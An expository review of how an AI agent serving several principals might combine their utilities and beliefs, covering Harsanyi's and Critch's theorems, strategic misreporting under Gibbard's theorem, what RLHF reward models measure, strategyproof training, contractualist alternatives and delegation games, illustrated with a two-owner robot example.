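It also matters who bears the risk of a bet. Gilboa and colleagues think the case for restricting bets is strongest for institutions that manage other people's money, such as pension funds. The same reasoning applies to governments that share an AI system, because an official who makes an overconfident forecast would be betting with the interests of citizens who may never have shared that belief.

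### Critch's own assessment

Critch treats his theorem as a description of what Pareto optimality leads to, not as a recommendation for building agents. "I don't think that's how you should do things," he told Filan. He also sees the theorem as partly a negative result, because he thinks the process it describes can turn out badly.

Critch's main worry is that people will agree because of false beliefs. In his example, he agrees to the podcast interview because he thinks the recording software protects his privacy, while Filan knows that it doesn't. Both like the plan, but Critch would have refused if he had known the truth. An AI system that follows the rule would settle a small bet of this kind at every step. When Filan asked how the research might do harm, Critch described someone taking the formula and running it. Everyone would join eagerly, and those with false beliefs would then "end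 up getting really screwed over".

He sees a conflict between fairness and cooperation and doesn't claim to know the right balance. He thinks fixed weights lose some cooperation, but that a designer who uses them should also add a fairness constraint.

Critch's most practical proposal is that principals should share information first. Designers should leave people's preferences alone as far as possible, but people can improve one another's beliefs. Critch says this opportunity is completely missing from the paper, and he would like to see mechanisms that help institutions governing powerful AI systems share what they know.

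Sharing evidence can remove the owners' reason to bet on the cake. Suppose Alice and Bob both started with a probability of 0.5 that the cake is red. Alice then heard from a source who is right 90% of the time that it is red, and Bob heard from an equally reliable, independent source that it is green. If they exchange these tips, the tips cancel out and both return to 0.5. Each now expects 15 from the bet and 20 from halving the cake, so they agree to halve it, and this time the agreement isn't spurious.

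But a well-informed owner may prefer to stay silent. If Alice's source is right 99% of the time, she expects 29.7 from the bet. If she and Bob exchanged information, both would think red about 92% likely. The bet would then be worth only 2.5 to Bob, and a robot with equal weights would halve the cake, giving Alice 20. Critch suggests that institutions with more information might at first get a small benefit for it, perhaps by selling it to the others.

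Averaging beliefs can give a worse result than sharing information, as Brandl shows with an example based on work by Mongin and Pivato. Two people consider three horses equally likely to win a race. One privately learns that horse 1 can't run, and the other learns the same about horse 2. Each now gives horse 3 a probability of ½, so each is indifferent between a bet on horse 3 and a bet that one of the other two will win. The 2004 rule requires the agent to be indifferent as well, although both people would know that horse 3 will win if they shared their information.

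### Should rational principals disagree at all?

Early in the interview, Filan asked Critch whether it is irrational for two people to keep disagreeing. In 1976 the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that if two people have the same prior, and their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal. Common knowledge means that each person knows the other's probability, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on without end.

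An example from Mongin shows how people can learn what they need from each other's opinions alone. Two people each draw a ball from an urn in which one ball in ten is white and the rest are black, then put it back without showing it to the other. They tell each other only their estimates of the probability that the total number of white balls drawn is even. Someone who drew white needs the other person to have drawn white too, and says 0.1. Someone who drew black says 0.9. If both say 0.1, each can work out that the other drew white, so both change their answer to 1.

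A related result in economics is that once Bayesian traders with a common prior have reached an efficient allocation, new information can't lead them to make a further trade that all of them accept. *Inertial Updating with General Information* (2025) summarizes this standard result and shows how it can fail when traders respond to more general kinds of public information. In its example, two traders each start with 5 units of a good in each of three states. After the same news they disagree, and both prefer a trade that gives one of them 5.30 units in the second state and 4.81 in each of the others, with the rest going to the other trader.

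Critch answers that neither of Aumann's assumptions is close to true of people. People get their priors from different genes, cultures and educations, long before they meet most of the people they disagree with. Common knowledge is also rarer than it seems. Two people may argue about whether a loss of privacy would cause "distress" without ever noticing that they mean different things by the word. Critch says that whenever he has pursued a lasting disagreement for long enough, he has found some confusion or difference in information behind it.

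Aumann's result does not refute the theorem, because Critch's rule reduces to Harsanyi's fixed weights when principals share a prior. The result affects only how often the weights shift. But the theorem assumes that each principal knows the other's prior, which counts against using the rule in practice if most disagreements come from misunderstandings. In that case, principals would do better to keep talking than to let the agent settle a bet that neither has understood.

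Filan also suggested that people can change their priors by reasoning, for instance when they learn a new rule of inference. Critch replied that someone who does this is changing which Bayesian they are rather than updating as one. He agreed that people do this all the time and called it a major shortcoming of his framework, which treats principals as Bayesians. If Bob thinks harder after the robot has started and realizes that his prior was unreasonable, the robot will still judge him by his original forecasts.

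## Learning a weighted sum from people's reports and choices

Harsanyi's theorem and Critch's rule both assume that the principals' utilities and beliefs are already known. A real agent has to learn them by asking people or watching what they do. People who know how the agent will use their answers may have a reason to lie, and even honest answers may contain too little information to recover the weighted sum.

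### How Bob gains by misreporting his utilities

Suppose the robot gives Alice a weight of 0.45 and Bob a weight of 0.55, and asks each of them what the plans are worth. If both answer honestly, X scores 0.45, Y scores 0.55 and Z scores 0.6, so the robot divides its day. But if Bob says Z is worth 0.4 to him instead of 0.6, Z's score falls to 0.45 × 0.6 + 0.55 × 0.4 = 0.49. The robot then picks Y and works for Bob all day. Bob's true utility rises from 0.6 to 1, and Alice's falls from 0.6 to 0.

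Rescaling everyone's utilities to the range 0 to 1 doesn't prevent this, because Bob's false report already runs from 0 to 1. He has only exaggerated how much he dislikes the compromise.

Alice can misreport too. If she expects Bob to report 0.4 for Z, she can report 0.75, which raises its score to 0.56, and the robot divides its day again. Her best report therefore depends on his. But if reports have to stay between 0 and 1 and Bob reports 0 for Z, its score can't rise above 0.45, so the robot won't choose it whatever Alice reports. Because Bob has more than half of the weight, he can always get the plan he wants by reporting 1 for it and 0 for the others.

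### Gibbard's theorem

A different rule might remove the temptation to lie, but the philosopher Allan Gibbard proved in 1978 that the options are very limited. Fickinger and colleagues build on this result. They call a procedure straightforward if everyone has a strategy that is best for them whatever the others do. Roughly, Gibbard showed that every straightforward procedure is a lottery over procedures of two kinds:

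- those in which only two outcomes are possible;
- those in which one person alone determines the outcome, by choosing from a fixed menu.

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) states the better-known version, for voting rules that don't use chance. If at least three options can win and no voter is a dictator, some voter can sometimes gain by voting dishonestly.

The robot could follow a procedure of the second kind by picking Alice with probability 0.45 or Bob with probability 0.55 and doing what that owner wants. Neither owner can gain by lying under this procedure, which is called a random dictatorship. But it violates the Pareto principle, because the robot always chooses X or Y, so Alice's expected utility is 0.45 and Bob's is 0.55, and both would rather have Z for certain. The designer could instead rule out X in advance and let the owners vote between Y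 and Z, but would have to decide which plan to exclude without knowing what the owners want.

### Learning from people's own work

Fickinger and colleagues apply Gibbard's theorem to robots that learn by watching people. Several people each demonstrate a task, and the robot infers what they value and then acts to maximize the sum of their rewards. The theorem applies because a demonstration is a kind of report.

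A person can also work out how to lie without much difficulty. One common learning method fits a reward function under which the robot's behaviour matches the average of the demonstrations. Suppose Alice spends half of her demonstration in the garden, and Bob wants the robot to spend 70% of its time there. If he demonstrates 70%, the average is 60%, so he demonstrates 90% to bring the average to 70%. Fickinger and colleagues give an algorithm that finds the best false demonstration for this method in polynomial time, so the computation stays manageable as the task grows.

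Their way around the theorem is to learn from work that matters to the people who do it. Each person then maximizes

β × (value of their own work to them) + (expected value of the robot's work to them),

where β is the importance of the person's own work relative to the robot's. A setting with a high enough β is "collegial". If all rewards are whole numbers no larger than M, Fickinger and colleagues state that honesty is best under every learning method once β is above M. Doing anything but one's best work costs at least β, and the robot can't make up for more than M. (They define M as the largest reward for a single step. If the robot acts for several steps, the argument needs the largest total reward instead.)

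When rewards aren't whole numbers, β has to exceed M/γ, where γ is the smallest gap between anyone's best reward and their next best. For Alice and Bob, M is 1 and γ is 0.4, so their own work would have to matter to them more than 2.5 times as much as the robot's. This condition is demanding, and it gets harder to meet as the robot becomes more useful.

A lower β can still reduce lying. Fickinger and colleagues consider three people who vote on three options, with ties broken at random and each person's utilities adding up to 1. If the other two voters split between your second and third choices, voting for your favourite produces a three-way tie, worth 1/3 to you on average. You gain by switching to your second choice if it is worth more than 1/3 to you, which is true for a third of all possible utility functions. If β is 1 and you also receive the option you vote for, you gain by switching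 only if twice the value of your second choice is more than the value of your favourite plus 1/3. That is true for only a ninth of all utility functions.

Fickinger and colleagues' real-world example is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users in 2016. Within 24 hours, pranksters had taught it to post racist remarks. The researchers think this wouldn't have happened if Tay had learned from users' work accounts, where people face consequences for such remarks.

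Honest work is also limited because it shows only what people like best. Alice would demonstrate X and Bob would demonstrate Y, so the robot would never find out that Z is a good compromise. Fickinger and colleagues therefore propose a longer collaboration in which the robot lets a person benefit from each action only the first time they choose it. An impatient person chooses actions in order of preference, which reveals their whole ranking. An action earns one point for each person who chooses it first, half a point for each who chooses it second, and so on. The robot then picks an action at random, with probability proportional to its points. It also has an even chance of stopping early and picking any action with equal probability.

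With Alice and Bob, this robot would choose Z about 30% of the time. Its expected total utility would be 1.06, compared with 1.2 if it always chose Z. In general, the best possible total can be larger than the expected total by a factor that grows like √(m log m), where m is the number of actions.

### Misreporting beliefs to gain weight

Under Critch's rule, principals can also gain by misreporting their beliefs, as Alice did in the cake example. A reviewer of the 2018 paper by Desai and colleagues thought that rewarding accurate models "eliminates the problem of cheating", but gave no proof.

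The reviewer would be right if principals cared only about their log odds, but Alice wants cake. By her own beliefs, her expected log odds are highest when she states her real forecast p. Stating q instead lowers them by D(p, q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, at every observation. Her earlier lie, a forecast of 0.5 instead of 0.9, lowers her expected log odds by 0.37 but still raises her expected utility.

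The reviewer's idea is more plausible for a robot that runs for a long time, since each day that Alice repeats a lie lowers her weight in the sum. It doesn't work for an agent that makes one important decision.

### What a reward model trained on many people measures

Developers of language models often learn preferences through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Annotators see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. The developers fit a reward model, which gives every response a score, and then train the language model to produce responses with high scores. The usual fit assumes that an annotator prefers response A to response B with probability

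σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ)

and r is the reward. This is called the Bradley–Terry model. It uses the same r for all annotators, as if they differed only by chance.

If people want different things, the reward model can rank responses differently from the sum of their utilities. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) shows this with two groups. Suppose response A is worth 1 more than response B to 70% of people and 10 less to the other 30%. On average A is worth 2.3 less, so B has the higher total utility. But people in the larger group pick A 73% of the time, and people in the smaller group almost never do, so A wins 51% of all comparisons and gets the higher reward. A would still get the higher reward if the smaller group's dislike of it were a thousand times as strong.

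Collecting more comparisons of this kind doesn't help, because A would also win 51% of the time if it were worth 0.05 more than B to everyone, and then A would be the right choice. In the survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain that, in general, overall win rates can't reliably identify the response with the highest average utility unless the probability of choosing one response over another rises linearly with the difference in their utilities.

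What the reward model does recover is a ranking by Borda count, a voting rule from the 18th century. In this setting, a response's Borda score is the share of comparisons it wins against a randomly drawn alternative. The proof is short. At the best fit, a small change in any response's reward doesn't improve the fit, and this means that

actual win rate of y = average of σ(r(y) − r(z)) over the alternatives z.

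The right-hand side rises with r(y), so a response with a higher win rate has a higher reward. This assumes that the reward model can give each response any score.

Now suppose that the robot has 100 owners, 45 with Alice's utilities and 55 with Bob's, and that they always choose the plan they like better. Y wins 55% of its comparisons, Z wins 50% and X wins 45%, so a reward model ranks Y first, even though the sum of the owners' utilities is highest for Z. Everyone has answered honestly, but the robot works all day for the owners with Bob's utilities, which is the result Bob got earlier by lying.

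Inconsistent answers would improve the result. If the owners had the same utilities but chose with the probabilities in the Bradley–Terry model, Z would win most often. A utility difference of 0.6 would produce a more lopsided split than a difference of 0.4, so the win rates would partly reflect how strongly people feel.

Aouad and colleagues also calculate each person's weight. If utilities are linear in features of the responses, and the differences between paired responses follow a normal distribution, the fitted reward is proportional to a weighted sum of people's utilities. This looks like Harsanyi's formula, but the fitting method sets each person's weight to the average variance of their choices. People with the strongest preferences get almost no weight, because they are nearly certain about every comparison and their choices have almost no variance.

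A reward model can violate the Pareto principle. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that, when the reward has to be linear in fixed features, every annotator can prefer one response to another and the model can still score the preferred response lower. This can happen because a single set of parameters has to fit all the comparisons, and the comparisons on which people disagree can outweigh the one on which they agree. Halpern and colleagues also report that adding near-copies of one response can change the scores of unrelated responses.

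The survey discusses how far the standard method can fall short of the best possible average utility. Suppose utilities lie between 0 and 1 and people choose one response over another with probability σ(η × the difference in utility), so a larger η means more consistent choices. In the worst case, the best possible average utility is at least about η times what the standard method achieves. No method that uses one comparison per person can guarantee a ratio below about η/2. A newer method, Nash learning from human feedback, reaches that limit. It looks directly for a policy whose responses win at least half of their comparisons against those of any other policy, without fitting a reward first.

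With only one comparison per person, developers can't distinguish an indifferent population from one split evenly between strong opposing views. If they ask each person for two comparisons and keep the pairs together, they can, under mild conditions, work out how common each set of preferences is. They could then maximize whatever combination of utilities they choose.

### The sign estimator

Aouad and colleagues want to recover the average utility from single comparisons, and cite Harsanyi's theorem as the reason to care about the average. Their method assumes that people's utilities are distributed symmetrically around the average, so that any deviation is as common as its opposite.

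If two responses have the same average utility, symmetry makes the deviations cancel out, and each response wins half the time. If one has a higher average, it wins more than half the time, so the majority always prefers it, although the size of the majority may be misleading. The sign estimator therefore uses only the direction of the majority's preference. It picks the reward model that agrees with as many of the annotators' choices as possible, whereas the standard model is fitted to how often people made each choice. Finding the exact optimum is computationally hard, so Aouad and colleagues use a smooth approximation and sharpen it during training.

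The assumption matters a lot. The group of 70% and 30% isn't symmetric, and 51% of its choices still favour A, so the sign estimator would make the same mistake as the standard method and choose Y for the 100 owners.

To test the method on a population with a known average utility, Aouad and colleagues used 200 "digital twins", simulated people based on real survey participants who had each answered about 500 questions. For 43,834 pairs of responses, they gave the language model GPT-4o-mini a summary of each twin's answers and asked how likely that person was to prefer one response to the other. They fitted a utility function to each twin and treated the average of these functions as the true average utility. They then drew individual choices from the twins and compared what each method could recover from those choices.

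| Measure | Standard fit | Sign estimator |
|---|---|---|
| Angle between the estimated and true average | 63° | 42° |
| Pairs ranked differently from the true average | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| The same, with the differences between twins magnified 12 times | 18.2% | 11.2% |

The improvement is substantial, even though the twins' utilities didn't satisfy the symmetry assumption. But the paper says disagreement dropped by about 40%, while the figures in the second row give 29%. Also, one language model simulated all the twins, and they disagreed by only 10 percentage points on average. Real people may differ more, and less symmetrically.

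Aouad and colleagues note in a footnote that their utilities are for outcomes that are certain, while Harsanyi's are for lotteries. This difference matters because Harsanyi's theorem applies to utilities that describe which gambles a person would accept, while the sign estimator's utilities come from how consistently people choose between two responses. Because the model assumes that everyone's choices contain the same amount of random noise, someone who answers more consistently counts as caring more. Harsanyi's theorem doesn't show that an agent should add up utilities measured this way.

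### Strategyproof training

The last two subsections assumed honest annotators. A training method is strategyproof if nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) study which methods are strategyproof when utilities are linear in known features. They summarize a model by its impact, a list of numbers giving the average effect of its choices on each feature. Each person's welfare is then a linear function of the impact, and the possible impacts form a convex set, as do the profiles of expected utilities in the proof of Harsanyi's theorem.

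They show that a method is strategyproof exactly when it gives each person their favourite impact from a menu that depends only on the other people's reports. One family of such methods holds a separate vote on each query, where extra votes for an answer never make it less likely to be chosen. People can say which answer they prefer but not how strongly, so they can't exaggerate. Gibbard's theorem doesn't rule out these methods because it assumes people may have a much wider range of preferences than linear ones.

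Random dictatorship belongs to this family. The developers don't have to draw a person for each query, because a single model that randomizes its answers can have the same average impact. But the loss of welfare can be arbitrarily large. It is worst when a small group feels strongly about something and a large majority weakly prefers the opposite, as in the example with 70% and 30%.

Ordinary RLHF comes close to being strategyproof. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that if the training queries are representative of those the model will face, the fitted model has the same average impact as one that answers each query as a randomly drawn annotator would. As annotators become perfectly consistent, the method becomes strategyproof. The 100 owners, for example, can't exaggerate how much they dislike Z, because a comparison doesn't record how strongly they feel. For the same reason, the robot can't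 learn that Z is a good compromise.

In practice annotators give a limited number of noisy answers, and they can then gain by manipulating them. Wojtowicz and colleagues describe a method for this case by Kleine Buening and colleagues. It takes the median of separate estimates and is approximately strategyproof. A median is harder to manipulate than an average. Suppose three owners want the robot to spend 20%, 50% and 70% of its time in the garden. If the third owner claims to want 90%, the average rises from 47% to 53%, but the median stays at 50%.

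Developers can also search for profitable lies during training and penalize the system for rewarding them, as researchers have done for auctions run by neural networks. An and Du warn that such searches can miss the most profitable lie, so a system that looks safe in training can still fail against someone who searches harder for a profitable lie.

Wojtowicz and colleagues also compared methods on people's real choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and responses from language models. Random dictatorship lost only a limited part of the achievable welfare, because the worst-case pattern didn't occur in these datasets. But in the language model data, which came from 2,387 annotators, random dictatorship, RLHF and maximizing the sum of utilities each left some people worse off than if the model had chosen at random.

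The designer can rule this out by setting a minimum welfare for each person. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the best model still maximizes a weighted sum, with extra weight for those who would otherwise fall below their minimum. But the weights then depend on what people report, so people can again gain by lying. Suppose Alice and Bob have equal weights and the robot guarantees Bob a utility of 0.6, which Z gives him. If Bob reports that Z is worth only 0.55 to him, the robot has to replace Z with Y one time in nine to meet the guarantee, and his true expected utility rises to 0.64.

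## What it means for an agent to share the utility of many principals

An agent with one principal is aligned when it shares that principal's utility function. With several principals, "sharing their utility" can mean at least four different things:

- Matching: the agent's utility function equals each principal's, up to a positive affine transformation.
- Composite: the agent's utility function is a fixed weighted sum of the principals' utility functions.
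- Unanimity: the agent shares every preference that all the principals share.
- Endorsement: at every later point, each principal would still rather keep the agent than leave.

### Testing the four readings

The robot's preferences can't match both owners', because Alice wants X more than Y and Bob wants Y more than X. With equal weights, the composite utilities of X, Y and Z are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6. The robot therefore puts Z first and is indifferent between X and Y, a ranking that neither owner has. Of the three pairs of plans, it agrees with Alice only in preferring Z to Y, and with Bob only in preferring Z to X.

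The composite's utilities have a correlation of about 0.11 with each owner's, where 1 would mean identical preferences. This corresponds to about 0.33 on the scale for partial alignment that Sourbut and colleagues use. No robot can score higher with both owners at once, so even the best compromise has preferences barely like either owner's.

If two options are equally good for Bob, the composite robot prefers whichever is better for Alice, and likewise for Bob when the options are equally good for Alice. Sharing the owners' utility means agreeing with each of them in this conditional way, not resembling either one. The composite robot gives each owner 0.6, while a robot that copied Alice would give Bob nothing.

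When the principals share beliefs, requiring unanimity guarantees each of them little. By Harsanyi's theorem, an expected-utility agent that satisfies strong Pareto maximizes a weighted sum of their utilities in which every weight is positive. But the weights can be 0.99 for Alice and 0.01 for Bob, in which case the robot works for Alice all day and Bob would hardly consider it his as well.

Endorsement depends on what each owner could get elsewhere. If the alternative is no help at all, both will keep a robot that carries out Z. Suppose instead that half a day is worth only 0.45 to each, and the robot tosses a coin once to decide whom to serve for the whole year. Before the toss, both owners prefer this to divided days, but afterwards the loser has no reason to stay, so endorsement can fail even when they agree about the facts.

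| Principals | Matching | Composite | Unanimity | Endorsement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, while their preferences stay the same |
| Several, same utility function and beliefs | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, while their preferences stay the same |
| Several, different utilities, shared beliefs | No | Yes | Yes | Only while each expects more than they could get elsewhere |
| Several, different utilities and beliefs | No | Only by overriding some unanimous preferences or copying one principal | Yes, for a policy with shifting weights | Often not for whoever predicted worse |
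| Several, different utilities and discount rates, shared beliefs | No | Only over whole timelines, judged from the first day | Yes, if the weights follow the discount factors | Often not for the least patient |

Even the top row needs a qualification because, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out, people's preferences change, and not only because they learn more. Preferences also change when people drift, adapt to what is available or deliberately take up a new way of life. A system that serves only current preferences may end up steering those preferences. A system that combines a person's past, present and future preferences in effect treats one person as several principals and needs a weight for each.

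In the bottom row, the sum of the owners' discounted utilities is a fixed function of the whole timeline, so the robot can maximize it from the first day on, but it can't start over with the same weights each day. Pitis asks whether there is an "objective" rate of time preference. Such a rate would remove the conflict, but the robot would then judge plans by a discount rate that some of its owners don't have.

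### What is left to share when beliefs differ

In the cake bet, the robot gives a red cake to Alice and a green one to Bob. If its utility function depended only on who gets the cake, that function would have to rank "all to Alice" highest after a red cake and "all to Bob" highest after a green one. It can do both only if it values these two outcomes equally and values halving the cake no more than either. The robot would then follow the bet only because of how it breaks ties. So the owners have no useful utility function over outcomes to share with their robot.

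Alice and Bob can share a policy. Both want the robot to follow the bet, each for their own reasons, and both can check that it does. In Critch's mixture problem, the robot's utility function depends on whose model is true. Alice's does not, because she wants cake just as much if Bob's model is true.

Given what the agent knows, a policy the principals agree on may also be bad for all of them. Pitis notes that the rule gives a socially worse result when the agent knows more than its principals, and concludes that designers should try to unify the principals' probabilities. Suppose the robot knows that the baker makes as many red cakes as green ones. If it told the owners this and they believed it, both would choose to halve the cake.

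Groups that share money can sometimes keep a single utility function because, as in Wilson's syndicates, the members settle their bets when they divide the proceeds. Alice and Bob could do something similar by having the robot halve the cake and betting money with each other on its colour. If the stake is worth 10 units of utility to each, won or lost, each expects 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 10 = 28, slightly more than the 27 they expect from the robot's bet. The robot can then keep a fixed composite utility function, provided someone makes the loser pay.

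### Why the loser may leave

Suppose the robot cuts one cake today and another of the same colour tomorrow, and each owner could get half a cake, worth 20, elsewhere each day. With equal starting weights, whoever is right about the colour gets both cakes. Each owner is 90% sure of being right, so each expects 0.9 × 60 = 54, compared with 40 from halving both cakes.

If today's cake is red, Bob gets nothing today and knows he will get nothing tomorrow. He does better to leave and have his half cake elsewhere. If the shared robot can't run without him, Alice has to do the same. The winner ends up with 30 + 20 = 50 and the loser with 20. If both owners foresee this, each expects only 0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 20 = 47 at the start. Both would therefore like to commit in advance to staying, although one of them will later regret it.

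The commitment has to stop either owner from switching the robot off, changing its weights or withholding money and data it needs. It has to bind both, since each expects the other to lose. Critch and Russell recognize this problem. They expect that principals will usually keep some control over the agent, but they leave that case to future work. A family might rely on an ordinary contract, but two countries that share an AI system have no court that can reliably compel the loser to comply.

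When weight moves gradually, the losing principal may stay longer than an observer would expect. In the weather example, Bob is typically behind by 10 to 1 after 28 days. If he still trusts his model, he thinks he has been unlucky and expects the robot to be dividing its days again in about 22 days. In one of the grid-world runs, the losing principal's expectations also stayed high until the agent changed course. Bob would lose hope at once, however, if something happened that he had thought impossible.

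Renegotiation offers limited help. Under a Pareto-optimal policy, any change that Bob would welcome makes Alice worse off by her own beliefs. Even after a random shock disturbs an agreement, a better one can be hard to find. *Individual and Collective Welfare in Risk Sharing with Many States* (Echenique and Pourbabaee, 2024) shows that if risk-averse people share risks and each demands a minimum gain before accepting a new deal, the chance of finding one that suits everybody shrinks exponentially as the number of possible states grows. Bob's threat to leave gives him more leverage, because Alice then has to compare a new deal with half a cake instead of a whole one.

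If a designer can't count on the owners to stay committed, the design can leave the loser of a bet with enough to make staying worthwhile. In the example, the robot could bet today's cake and split tomorrow's evenly. Each owner expects 47 from this, and neither gains by leaving.

For principals with different discount rates, Pitis considers having the agent follow its original plan for a limited term of N steps, then return to the starting weights. In the work-and-play example, playing once and then working for 30 steps is better by the first day's preferences than working forever, whatever happens afterwards. A designer could also use terms for bets on forecasts, with each bet settling within a term and the loser regaining their weight when it ends. The owners would give up bets that take longer than a term to settle, but they would need less commitment.

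### Norms instead of combined preferences

Even if all the principals kept to the arrangement, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would consider their combined preferences the wrong target. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* builds on this critique with a review of 94 papers on aligning AI with human values. Most of those papers leave values undefined and rely heavily on preferences as a stand-in.

One of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' objections is that the preferences people report may not be the ones that matter. Suppose developers ask users whether they would enjoy a language model that can reproduce copyrighted stories, and most say yes. Adding up the answers may measure how much users would enjoy the model, but it doesn't settle whether the model should reproduce the stories, since copyright holders might deserve a veto. If most annotators don't notice a certain kind of discriminatory language,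 a model trained on their average judgment will go on producing it. It may be better to ask the people it harms.

They also doubt that all preferences fit on one scale. A person may be unable to rank some options, and comparisons between people need a moral justification that utility theory can't supply. Finally, they argue that a single powerful system maximizing humanity's combined preferences would face the same problems of information and computation as a central planner, and that every developer able to build it would have incentives to build something else. They expect such a project would more likely impose its creators' values on everyone.

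Their alternative is contractualism, which bases the standards for a system on an agreement among the people it affects. The standards depend on the system's role. For example, a self-driving car should follow the rules of the road, and an assistant should help its user without harming others. Some contractualists require only that everyone gains relative to a fair starting position. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues lean towards a stricter test, under which the standards must be justifiable to each person on grounds nobody could reasonably reject. Of the four readings, this is closest to endorsement, though it depends on what people have reason to accept and not on whether they would gain by leaving.

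If people fail to agree on norms, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would use the norms people would hypothetically agree to, or let each party run its own system if the systems have little effect on others. They admit that disagreement is more dangerous when the effects are large, but hope the parties would at least negotiate minimal safety standards. They also expect people to agree on norms much more easily than on how to weigh everyone's preferences.

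*Position* (2026) also opposes training AI towards a single average of human preferences, but its first priority is an objective floor of non-negotiable standards. It accepts that this floor would exclude a vast array of preferences people actually have.

### What a defender of aggregation can answer

Some of these objections don't apply to a robot with two owners. Alice and Bob don't need a central planner, and nobody has to be benevolent towards all of humanity to build their robot. The objection about reported preferences is mainly about data, since Harsanyi's theorem applies to any utility functions that meet its conditions, including ones that represent people's considered moral judgments.

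A defender can also use Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' own distinction between the procedure a system follows and the standard by which we judge it. The robot could follow simple norms from day to day, while its designers choose those norms by their effect on the composite utility. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that contractualist principles might have this kind of justification. But contractualism appeals to them because it doesn't need a universal ranking of consequences, so this reply won't satisfy them.

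A stronger answer is that making the agreement precise brings the weights back. Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025) develop the contractualist proposal in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, and two of them also worked on the original critique. They suggest measuring mutual benefit by the product of everyone's gains over what they would get without cooperating. This is the Nash bargaining solution, which implies a weight for each person. When full bargaining would take too many resources, they propose that people negotiate over the weights and let the system maximize expected utility. They call equal weights a reasonable default.

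The two sides therefore disagree less than they seem to, and much of their remaining disagreement is about where the weights come from. If Alice and Bob have negotiated the weights, then "maximize this weighted sum" is a norm they both accept. But they have to settle the weights once, because a robot that bargained again each time would have no lasting utility function.

This version of contractualism also has to compare people's utilities. Levine and colleagues want a system to choose how much to deliberate by maximizing the expected product of gains minus the cost of deliberation. If we triple Bob's numbers, the product triples but the cost doesn't, so the system may choose a costlier method although nobody's preferences have changed. Someone therefore has to fix a scale for the utilities before the system can choose a method.

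They also tested whether language models can switch between methods. The test used 240 cases for AI agents, such as deciding whether to open a protected file when its owner was unreachable. Following the usual rule gave the right answer in half of the cases, while in the other half, breaking it would benefit everyone involved. Models told to follow rules used little computation but did badly on the second half. Models told to simulate a negotiation were nearly perfect but used the most computation. Models told to choose a method first were usually accurate and used an amount of computation in between.

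The researchers based the correct answers on the contractualist ideal, so the experiment shows that models can follow this kind of reasoning when prompted, but it doesn't help decide between contractualism and aggregation.

### Giving each principal a separate agent

Alice and Bob could avoid this by buying a second robot. Each robot would match its owner's utility function, and each owner would get a full day of help, worth 1 instead of 0.6. This works well when the robots don't get in each other's way.

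Sourbut and colleagues study what happens when they do. In a delegation game, each principal has one agent, only the agents act, and the result for each principal depends on what all the agents do. The paper measures four things on a scale from 0 to 1:

- individual alignment: how similar an agent's preferences are to its principal's;
- individual capabilities: how close the agent comes to its best response to the others;
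- collective alignment: how similar the agents' preferences are to one another;
- collective capabilities: how much of the possible joint benefit the agents achieve despite their conflicting interests.

In the paper's example, two self-driving cars choose between an autobahn and a beach road. A car gets 6 if it takes the autobahn alone and 2 if it takes the beach road alone. If both take the same road, each gets 3 on the autobahn or 0 on the beach road. Suppose the passengers want exactly what their cars want. The autobahn is better for each car whatever the other does, so both take it and get 3. If they took turns on the beach road, each would average 4. Both passengers therefore do worse than they could, even though their cars are capable and perfectly aligned with them.

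The welfare loss can be almost total. Suppose Alice's and Bob's robots can each cooperate or grab. If both cooperate, each owner gets 0.99. If one grabs, its owner gets 1 and the other gets 0. If both grab, each owner gets 0.01. Grabbing is slightly better for a robot's own owner whatever the other robot does, so both robots grab and their owners lose nearly everything. Sourbut and colleagues prove that such losses can be arbitrarily close to the full range of possible welfare. In larger games, this can happen even when the agents' preferences are almost identical.

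The problem of weights remains even when agents cooperate well. An agent can be perfectly aligned with its principal while measuring utility on a different scale. Suppose Bob's robot uses his utilities multiplied by 3. If the two robots choose jointly among X, Y and Z and maximize the sum of their own utilities, they choose Y, just as a single robot did when Bob's numbers tripled, and Alice gets nothing even though both robots are perfectly aligned. Sourbut and colleagues show that perfect scores for individual alignment and for both kinds of capability guarantee only a Pareto-optimal result for the principals. To maximize the principals' total utility, the agents' scales must also have the same proportions as the principals' scales.

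The measure of collective alignment also needs careful interpretation. Alice's and Bob's preferences over the three plans score below 0.01, which is close to complete opposition, even though Z gives each of them a utility of 0.6. The score mostly reflects their conflict over X and Y.

In simulations with randomly generated games, the principals' welfare rose with each of the four measures. Alignment mattered more than capabilities, partly because agents can coordinate easily in small games. Alignment was also easier to estimate from data, since observing agents only when they act together doesn't show how capable each would be alone. The paper leaves cases where principals share an agent or act themselves to future work, so it doesn't directly compare separate agents with a shared one.

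Critch and Russell hope that shared systems will replace separate ones in some settings, such as an office assistant for a team, household robots for a family, or a security system for several companies or countries. Separate assistants may do nearly as well in offices and homes, because people who live or work together usually have other ways to settle conflicts. The case for sharing is strongest for rival countries, because their separate systems could do each other the most harm. But rival countries would also find it hardest to hold a losing party to the agreement.
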